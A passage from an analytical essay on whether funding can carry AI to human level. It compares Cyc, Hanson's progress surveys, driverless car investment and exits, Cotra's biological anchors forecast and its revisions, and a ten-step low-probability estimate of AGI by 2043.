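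Cycorp's customers, though, were paying for help with specific tasks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes banks that hoped to use Cyc to catch insider trading. In one case the system used common sense to link two people, combining an organisational chart that showed they had sat next to each other years before with the rule that people who sit together know each other. But staff still prepared Cyc for each new job by interviewing specialists and going through company documents, as knowledge engineers had done in 1985. Revenue from such work could keep Cycorp in business indefinitely without bringing the original goal any closer.

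A larger budget would probably have produced more entries without changing the result. Haigh suggests that Cyc failed partly because nobody could build a single consistent body of knowledge. Even "people can't fly" needs exceptions for passengers and for characters in stories, and each exception raises further questions. The growth of the collection also casts doubt on the forecast that there would soon be no common sense left to enter, though some of the later entries must have been specialist knowledge for customers.

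Cyc's developers also had little contact with people who might have pointed this out. They rarely tested it on public benchmarks and kept most of its code private, and outsiders found it hard to use. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it himself. Lenat dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, as shallow pattern-matching. A funder who had insisted on the tests in the 1985 plan might have ended the project, rightly, within ten years.

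Language models learned much of the knowledge Lenat wanted from huge amounts of text, without anyone writing it as rules. GPT-4's final training run cost about a fifth as much as Cyc, although OpenAI's whole research budget was far larger. Lenat couldn't have trained such a model in 1984, because no budget could have bought the computation and very little of the text was digital.

### Measuring the distance in years of research

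Lenat estimated how many years of human work his goal would take. Such an estimate has the advantage of not depending on wages or chip prices, but it assumes that the method will work and that each year of research produces about as much progress as the last. A better-known calculation about the whole of AI also relies on the second assumption.

The economist Robin Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993. At a conference in his old field in 2012, he asked people with twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* gives their answers and others he collected up to 2017. He asked about each subfield as people had understood it twenty years before, so that nobody could pick out a successful area with hindsight.

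Many of the answers were between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, Cyc's field. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, Wendy Hall said the same of computer-assisted training, and Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for programs that explain themselves in terms people can understand. Boi Faltings reported that programs for solving constraint problems, such as drawing up a timetable, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

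If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20 ÷ *f* − 20 years, which is 180 years if *f* is 10% and 380 if it is 5%. Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. He later estimated that half the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries, and that a system that could do nearly everything would take longer.

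Other evidence from the same period pointed to much shorter times. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers who were asked for a date usually expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. One explanation she considered for the difference was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields. A larger survey in 2016 also asked about fractions of progress, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from the answers in the same way. All the answers together imply a wait of 36 years, until 2056. Answers from people with at least twenty years in their subfield, the kind Hanson had asked, imply 142 years. Experience seems to have made researchers more pessimistic, or else newcomers had joined the fastest-moving subfields.

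Language is the clearest test. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied that programs would reach human level in about 2093 if progress stayed steady. Henry Kautz's answer of 10% for the same field in 2016 implied 2196, although he noticed that progress had sped up in the previous five years. Within about a decade of both answers, language models could translate, summarise and hold a conversation on almost any subject. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% both relevant and worth saying. Current models describe ordinary videos fluently and mostly correctly.

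The extrapolation failed for language because progress was not steady. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, or 0.25% a year, would need another 380 years at that pace, but only about 19 if its speed began to double every three years. Budgets, chips and methods all improved rapidly after 2012, and the subfields turned out to be less separate than the question implied, because neural networks trained on large amounts of data advanced many of them together. A straight-line calculation also cannot account for the acceleration that many respondents reported. According to AI Impacts, 44% of the people who answered Hanson on this point had seen progress accelerate, as had 67% in the 2016 survey.

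Hanson's method is more useful as a warning that abilities advance unevenly than as a forecast. The models that proved famous theorems in 2026 still fell short of the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's tests, and the slowest subfield could delay a system that has to do nearly everything. But his estimate of centuries would be right only if progress now slowed to a small fraction of its recent pace and stayed slow for generations.

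## Driverless cars: which funders left before the last stage

DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle in the 1980s, and companies took up the idea again about twenty years later. Their work is the closest thing in AI to a completed test of the funding argument. Early demonstrations were convincing, but the remaining work took much longer than anyone had promised, and several large funders left before it was done. Alphabet, Google's parent company, stayed, and its Waymo cars now provide more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week.

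### The promises and the money

Google began its driverless car project in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. Company leaders thought so too, and several gave dates for its arrival.

| Who | Promise | What happened |
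|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021 | Ford stopped funding the work in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its first paid driverless rides came in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

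In October 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that by one estimate the industry had put more than $100 billion into driverless cars, and that nobody had yet found a way to profit from them on a large scale. That investment is about 500 times what Cyc cost over forty years.

### Three funders that left

Uber started its self-driving unit in 2015, partly because it feared that a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut it. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso still invested $1 billion in the unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Then the pandemic cut demand for rides, when Uber had already promised shareholders a profit, on its own adjusted measure, by the end of 2021. In December 2020 it agreed to hand the unit to a start-up called Aurora. Uber received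 shares rather than cash, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Ford committed $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017. Volkswagen later put in $2.6 billion, of which $1 billion was cash and the rest was a subsidiary that the companies valued at $1.6 billion. Both companies stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford shifted to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

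General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, once predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Traffic Technology Today. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet, and the state suspended Cruise's permit. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. *Cruise Robotaxi Service Is Dead As GM Pivots* (Stumpf, 2024) reports that GM cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand, and that Barra said robotaxis were not GM's core business.

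Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts GM's investment at $2.4 billion, but Traffic Technology Today reports that GM put in more than $10 billion. Honda, SoftBank and others had also invested, so the larger figure is probably closer to the cost of the whole venture than to GM's share. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

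All three exits came after a competitor had shown that the goal was within reach. Uber sold two months after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, and by the time GM left, Waymo was also carrying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The funders had good reason to doubt that their own companies would get a return, but that doesn't mean they thought driverless cars were impossible or too expensive for anyone to finish.

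### The march of nines

Most driving is routine, so a program can handle nearly all of it and still be unsafe without supervision. The difficulty comes from events that are each rare but numerous in total. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dead traffic lights, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them. The following April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road and then drove into it, although its system had detected that the water might be too deep. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes both cases.

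One repair may not fix such a fault. Waymo said in November 2025 that it had repaired software that let its cars pass stopped school buses. A year later the US road safety regulator was investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

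Karpathy calls the slow removal of these failures a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.999% is five. Each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, and he thinks each takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. The table applies that pace to a service with 500,000 rides a week, starting from a demonstration that works 90% of the time.

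| Rides without a failure | Failures a week | Share of the work done | Years since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 40% | 1.7–2.5 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 60% | 3.3–5 |
| 99.99% | 50 | 80% | 5–7.5 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100% | 6.7–10 |

So four-fifths of the work is still ahead at the time of the demonstration. Counting from Karpathy's ride in 2014, driverless cars would have reached five nines (99.999% reliability) between about 2021 and 2024, roughly when Waymo was spreading beyond Phoenix. The match is partly luck, since he was guessing at the number of nines and one smooth ride can't show that a car is 90% reliable.

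Robotaxis also start to be comparable to human drivers at about five nines, meaning that 99.999% of rides succeed. If the average ride is four miles (an invented figure), that is one failure every 400,000 miles. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers on similar streets have a crash that injures someone about every 265,000 miles.

Taken literally, Karpathy's rule contradicts the first premise of the funding argument, that each stage costs more than the one before. The fifth nine takes as much work as the second, but a customer would notice much less improvement, because the second nine prevents 45,000 failures a week and the fifth prevents 45. A funder watching from outside sees the same bill for smaller and smaller improvements, and may stop for that reason.

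The rule probably understates the cost, though, because engineers have to find a failure before they can correct it. Seeing a particular kind of failure a hundred times takes 1,000 rides if it happens on one ride in ten, and 10 million if it happens on one in 100,000. Simulation can replace some of that driving. Paying passengers can cover some of its cost, but only once the car is good enough to carry them.

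### The funder that stayed

Waymo's costs did rise. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, according to documents from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, had costs of about $2.4 billion. Much of the recent money went on cars and new cities, so the increase doesn't show that the last nines of reliability took more research than the first ones. But a company that wanted to turn the research into a business had to pay for the cars and the expansion too.

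Investors put about $3 billion into Waymo in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024, with Alphabet taking part each time. In February 2026, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a further $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and named three outside firms as leaders of the round. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet was supplying $13 billion of it, which would leave $3 billion from other investors. Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026) cites a reported interest rate of 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which suggests the lenders saw considerable risk.

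Waymo's rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the same growth could bring a million a week by early 2026, but Waymo had reached only a little over 400,000 by February. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reported that in October Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas and still aiming for a million by the end of the year. It had about 4,000 cars, each giving about 18 rides a day. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which could provide 2.5 million rides a week at that rate.

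None of this makes a profit yet. Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would come to about $315 a ride, although a good part of it would be spending on future growth. Karpathy also suspects that staff in remote centres help the cars more than passengers realise, though he admits he doesn't know the details. Remote staff can make mistakes too. In January 2026 one wrongly confirmed that no children were near a school bus, and the waiting car drove on.

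Waymo's safety record is much better than its finances. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo produced those figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, found a similar result for the 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The advantage varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

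The comparison slightly favors the cars. They often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, and the institute's study period included no driverless trips on freeways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, says company totals can also hide rare failures and traffic jams, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Deaths are still too rare to compare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even at the human rate there would be only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. But the cars' advantage of about 80% on injuries is too large for these objections to explain. Alphabet has paid for a car that drives more safely than people on the streets where it operates, though no driverless car can yet drive anywhere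 in any conditions.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies can earn money from an imperfect product more easily than the carmakers can. A car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs someone in the driver's seat, so a taxi company would pay for both the sensors and the driver's wages. It would earn almost nothing extra until the car was reliable enough to run without a driver. A language model that is right 90% of the time can be worth paying for straight away, because the user can check its drafts and throw away the bad ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already have large sales from models that make mistakes. Patel pointed to another advantage, that serving one more customer with software costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, but warned that some software also needs to be extremely reliable, since a single error could expose the personal data of millions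 of people.

The advantage shrinks as AI takes on work that nobody checks. Like a driverless car, a model that runs a company's accounts unsupervised has no one to catch its mistakes, so the firm that sells it may have to pay for several more nines of reliability before customers will trust it. Companies that earn well from supervised AI might decide to stop there. Ford and GM made a similar choice when they gave up robotaxis for driver assistance, which sells without the last nines. Income from a partial success can draw a funder away from the original goal, as Cycorp's contracts did.

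However, the work continued after three of the four projects lost their backers. A prediction in 2016 that most backers would lose patience would have been right about Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and GM, but driverless cars still went on to carry passengers. The abandoned projects also partly survived. Aurora, which took over Uber's unit, began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, and Argo's founders started a new self-driving truck company with money from SoftBank. Uber returned as a partner, and its app began sending passengers Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta.

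Alphabet could afford to be patient with Waymo because it was small beside the rest of the business. The loss at Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, equalled about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Cruise was a much heavier burden for GM, losing $2.7 billion in 2023, when GM's net profit was $10.1 billion. Frontier AI is too expensive for even Alphabet to fund as easily as it funded Waymo. Waymo's funding rounds since 2020 and its loan total about $32 billion, while Alphabet's capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips for AI, was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more that quarter than the cash its businesses generated, and it sold bonds and new shares to help pay for AI.

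## The biological anchors estimate: pricing the training run from the brain

Nobody can count the failures that remain before human-level AI, as the funders of driverless cars could, so several researchers have estimated its cost from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute the final training run would need, how quickly the price of that compute would fall, and when somebody would be willing to pay it. Her median date was about 2050.

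The foundation wanted a date because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), it probably held most of the money in AI safety and had to decide when to spend it. Cotra's dates are for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably have that effect, although high running costs or regulation might delay it. The dates are therefore close to, but not quite the same as, dates for human-level AI.

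### The brain as a computer

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. He reckoned that a program needed about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

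Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, made a more thorough estimate in 2020. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. The plausible range runs from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, because it is uncertain how much calculation a signal represents. Cotra used 10¹⁵ as her central figure.

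Moravec was right about the hardware. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* puts the H100 chip at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar of its price, so enough chips to match Moravec's figure now cost about $4,500, and enough to match Carlsmith's cost about $45,000. But a human-level program also has to be trained, and Cotra set out to estimate the cost of that training.

### Six ways to count the learning

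She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Each gives the compute a training run would need with 2020 methods. The costs in the table use her forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2025 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one person growing up | 10²⁸ | $25 billion | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | $25 trillion | 20% |
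| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | $7,500 trillion | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | $75,000 trillion | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | $250 million trillion | 15% |
| Evolution: all animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | $250 billion trillion | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats training as equivalent to growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI needs much more experience than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still far below human level.

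For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that on average each did about as much computation as a tiny worm (10,000 FLOP per second), and that evolution took roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

The three neural network anchors start from a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. That is ten times the brain's rate, because Cotra thought human designs would be somewhat less efficient than nature's. The anchors differ in what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is clear at once if the model predicts the next word, but might take years if it runs a company. The typical horizons are 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year, and Cotra named horizon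 length as her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor also assumes that feedback takes years to arrive, but its model is much more compact, with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact.

She also used an economic argument to discount the cheapest possibilities. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. Companies could easily have paid for somewhat larger runs, and would have made a fortune if one had produced transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to anything below 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. The argument is reasonable for small sums but gets weaker as the cost rises, because a company that isn't sure a $10 billion run will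 work may not try it, even if it would have been profitable.

The medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, so a lot depends on the weights, which Cotra set using her own judgement. She described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

### One anchor, from compute to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight. Its model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Smaller neural networks need more data as they grow, and extending that trend gave Cotra about 10¹³ pieces of feedback. The training run is then a simple product:

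10¹⁶ FLOP a second × 32,000 seconds of experience × 10¹³ pieces of feedback ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

Her median is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values instead of multiplying the middle ones.

To convert compute into money, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

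The 1% ceiling is based on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, and NASA's budget during the Apollo programme peaked at about 0.8%. Cotra supposed that a government would spend slightly more on transformative AI, perhaps 1% of GDP a year for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost 1% of one year's GDP.

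The next table applies these assumptions to the medium-horizon anchor, with the compute required halving every three years from 2020. American GDP starts at $21 trillion and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Most anyone would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.4 × 10³³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $24,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 9.4 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $150 trillion | $32 billion |
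| 2042 | 1.9 × 10³² | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | $4.2 trillion | $360 billion |
| 2047 | 5.9 × 10³¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | $330 billion | $470 billion |

Spending reaches its ceiling soon after 2042, when the run still costs about ten times too much, but chips and methods keep improving and the run becomes affordable in 2047. Even if nobody ever paid more than $1 billion, it would become affordable in about 2066, assuming that better methods eventually cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 and no more. So on Cotra's assumptions, a limit on spending delays the run by about two decades at most for this anchor. For the evolution anchor, which needs three million times as much compute, the same limit could keep the run unaffordable for the whole century.

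### The median date and its revisions

Cotra combined the anchors to estimate an 8% chance that someone could afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022). Her median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Some of the 22% chance that nobody could afford it by 2100 comes from her cautious assumption that nobody will succeed this century if the task needs more compute than the evolution anchor suggests.

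Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forward by ten years, to 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected. Her median moved earlier even though she had become less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion run by 2025, because she now thought transformative AI would cost less to build.

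She has since shortened her timelines again. For a milestone well short of transformative AI, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032.

### Her budgets and the real ones

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so this comparison uses estimates. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train in 2023 and that a run around 2028 would cost $6 billion. Steady growth between those figures would mean about $300 million in 2025 and $800 million in 2026. Cotra forecast $1 billion and $1.4 billion for those years, but only $2.8 billion for 2028. Against these estimates, she expected too much spending in 2025 and too little growth afterwards, but she was never off by more than about a factor of four.

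Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did much worse. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts they made in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which GPT-4 had probably already exceeded. They expected the cost to double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050, but the largest runs probably cost that much by 2025.

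Using the superforecasters' numbers for spending, chip prices and algorithms shifts the median in Cotra's model a great deal, to about 2090. Hadshar found that spending made the most difference. The superforecasters had in effect assumed that willingness to spend would stay low, an assumption that is central to the funding argument and has so far been badly wrong.

Cotra thought that whole projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training run, and she expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. At that ratio, a project with an $800 million final run in 2026 would cost between $1.6 billion and $8 billion in total. Wiblin expected the industry as a whole to invest $600 billion in data centres in 2026, which is about 2% of American GDP and more than twice NASA's peak share. The comparison is loose, because many companies share that cost, some of the building is outside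 the United States, and much of the capacity serves customers. Still, Manhattan and Apollo seem to be poor guides to a ceiling on AI spending as a whole, because a project that earns money can attract far more than one that only a government will pay for.

Cotra's largest error was about methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's data. Algorithms improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3-fold. The combined growth of effective compute was 10.7-fold a year instead of an expected 3.6-fold. (Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to even less, about 2.4-fold.)

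She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of programs that label photographs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved. But the photograph task was already fairly easy, and Astral Codex Ten argues that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the obvious improvements remain to be made.

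Using the threefold rate in the medium-horizon example moves the date from 2047 to 2033, but only if better methods can cut the computation needed for training by a factor of more than a million. Cotra limited the total reduction to between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. With a limit of 1,000-fold, faster progress reaches the limit by 2027 and the date moves only to 2044. The forecast therefore depends on how long algorithms can keep improving as well as on how fast they improve now, and six years of data provide little evidence about how long the improvement can last.

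As a rough estimate, eight years of better methods at the threefold rate would make the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of that $6 billion run equivalent to about 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than Cotra's short-horizon anchor requires, but less than a two-hundredth of what her medium-horizon anchor requires. If learning from quick feedback is enough, human-level AI may be affordable within a few years.

Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people seconds or hours and the world has not been transformed. This seems to confuse METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a finished model can complete, with Cotra's, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback could still manage long tasks, as current models increasingly do. Their success is, if anything, evidence for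 the short-horizon anchor, which implies a cheaper training run.

### Whether the brain can set a price

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach in 2021. He argued that the brain's compute reflects what the brain's design needs, and that an AI will have a different design. In his view, people with the right ideas may succeed with much less compute than Cotra's anchors suggest, while others can fail even with far more than a brain uses. He also thought such estimates had a poor record. In 1988 Moravec had calculated that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010, and when they did, nobody knew how to make them think.

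One reason to expect the designs to differ is that a company can give a model more experience by collecting more data. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or processing information twice as fast, as one reader pointed out in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. A model much smaller than a brain might therefore reach the same ability with more training.

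Cotra had some evidence that comparisons with nature are useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had looked at other technologies and found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. That range is wide but still informative. However, it applies to finished machines, while most of the uncertainty in Cotra's estimate is about training.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. It estimates the cost of one crude route, training an enormous model with roughly the techniques people already have. If that route would be affordable by some date, a cleverer route could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky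 had anticipated this defence, arguing that if a cheaper route is likely to appear first, a median of 2050 is predictably too late and people should not plan around it.

Yudkowsky and Cotra were both partly right. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but the new kind of method he expected has not appeared. Instead, the crude approach has become cheaper much faster than Cotra predicted.

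On Karnofsky's reading, the estimate is an upper limit on the cost, because it prices a crude route to human-level AI. If funders are willing to pay that much, funding won't run out too soon. But even an estimate of thousands of trillions of dollars wouldn't show that human-level AI is unaffordable, because someone may find a cheaper way to build it.

### Letting early AI pay for later AI

In Cotra's model, spending grows at the same rate whether or not AI has become useful. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, changed this in a 2023 model in which AI gradually takes over a larger share of people's work. Once AI can do enough to be clearly valuable, investors increase their spending faster. AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next stage cheaper while spending is rising.

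According to Astral Codex Ten, these feedbacks moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's data moved it to 2030. Davidson assumes that partial success brings in money, so the model counts against the premise that interim revenue won't raise the spending ceiling fast enough. Language models fit that assumption much better than driverless cars did.

The feedback through research, in which AI speeds up AI development, is harder to confirm. According to Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, it had barely begun, but METR later attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI's contribution.

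### Forecasts in 2026

Most forecasts that account for the growth of compute now fall well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Eli Lifland gave his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding as 2029, and his own as the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected AI to far surpass human ability about a year after that point, and Lifland about two years after.

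Other forecasters shortened their timelines during 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast of the year's progress in software engineering and AI generally from slightly slower than in 2025 to clearly faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research.

The superforecasters of 2022 were far more sceptical. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and only 3.75% for AI that raised world output by more than 15% in a year. They underestimated spending, which is a reason to discount those numbers, but they could still be right that AGI is difficult to build.

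The early dates should also be treated with some caution, because they are for coding, one of AI's strongest areas. AI could need several more years for work that is slow and hard to grade, and training might become expensive in that time. If the largest training run costs about $800 million in 2026 and that cost keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly $200 billion in 2032 and pass 1% of American GDP in 2033, about nine years earlier than Cotra expected.

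## The cost of running a human-level system

If running a human-level system cost more than employing a person, the company that built it might never earn back what it had spent on training. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) made the most detailed case for expecting this. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, and Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043 and entered the paper in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between 10% and 45%.

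The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, which had to cover inference, a share of the training cost and, for physical work, a robot body. An AI as clever as a person would not qualify if it cost $1,000 an hour, though they thought something like it might well exist by 2043.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

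They divided the question into ten steps and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
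| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not stop the work | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not stop the work | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A depression does not stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

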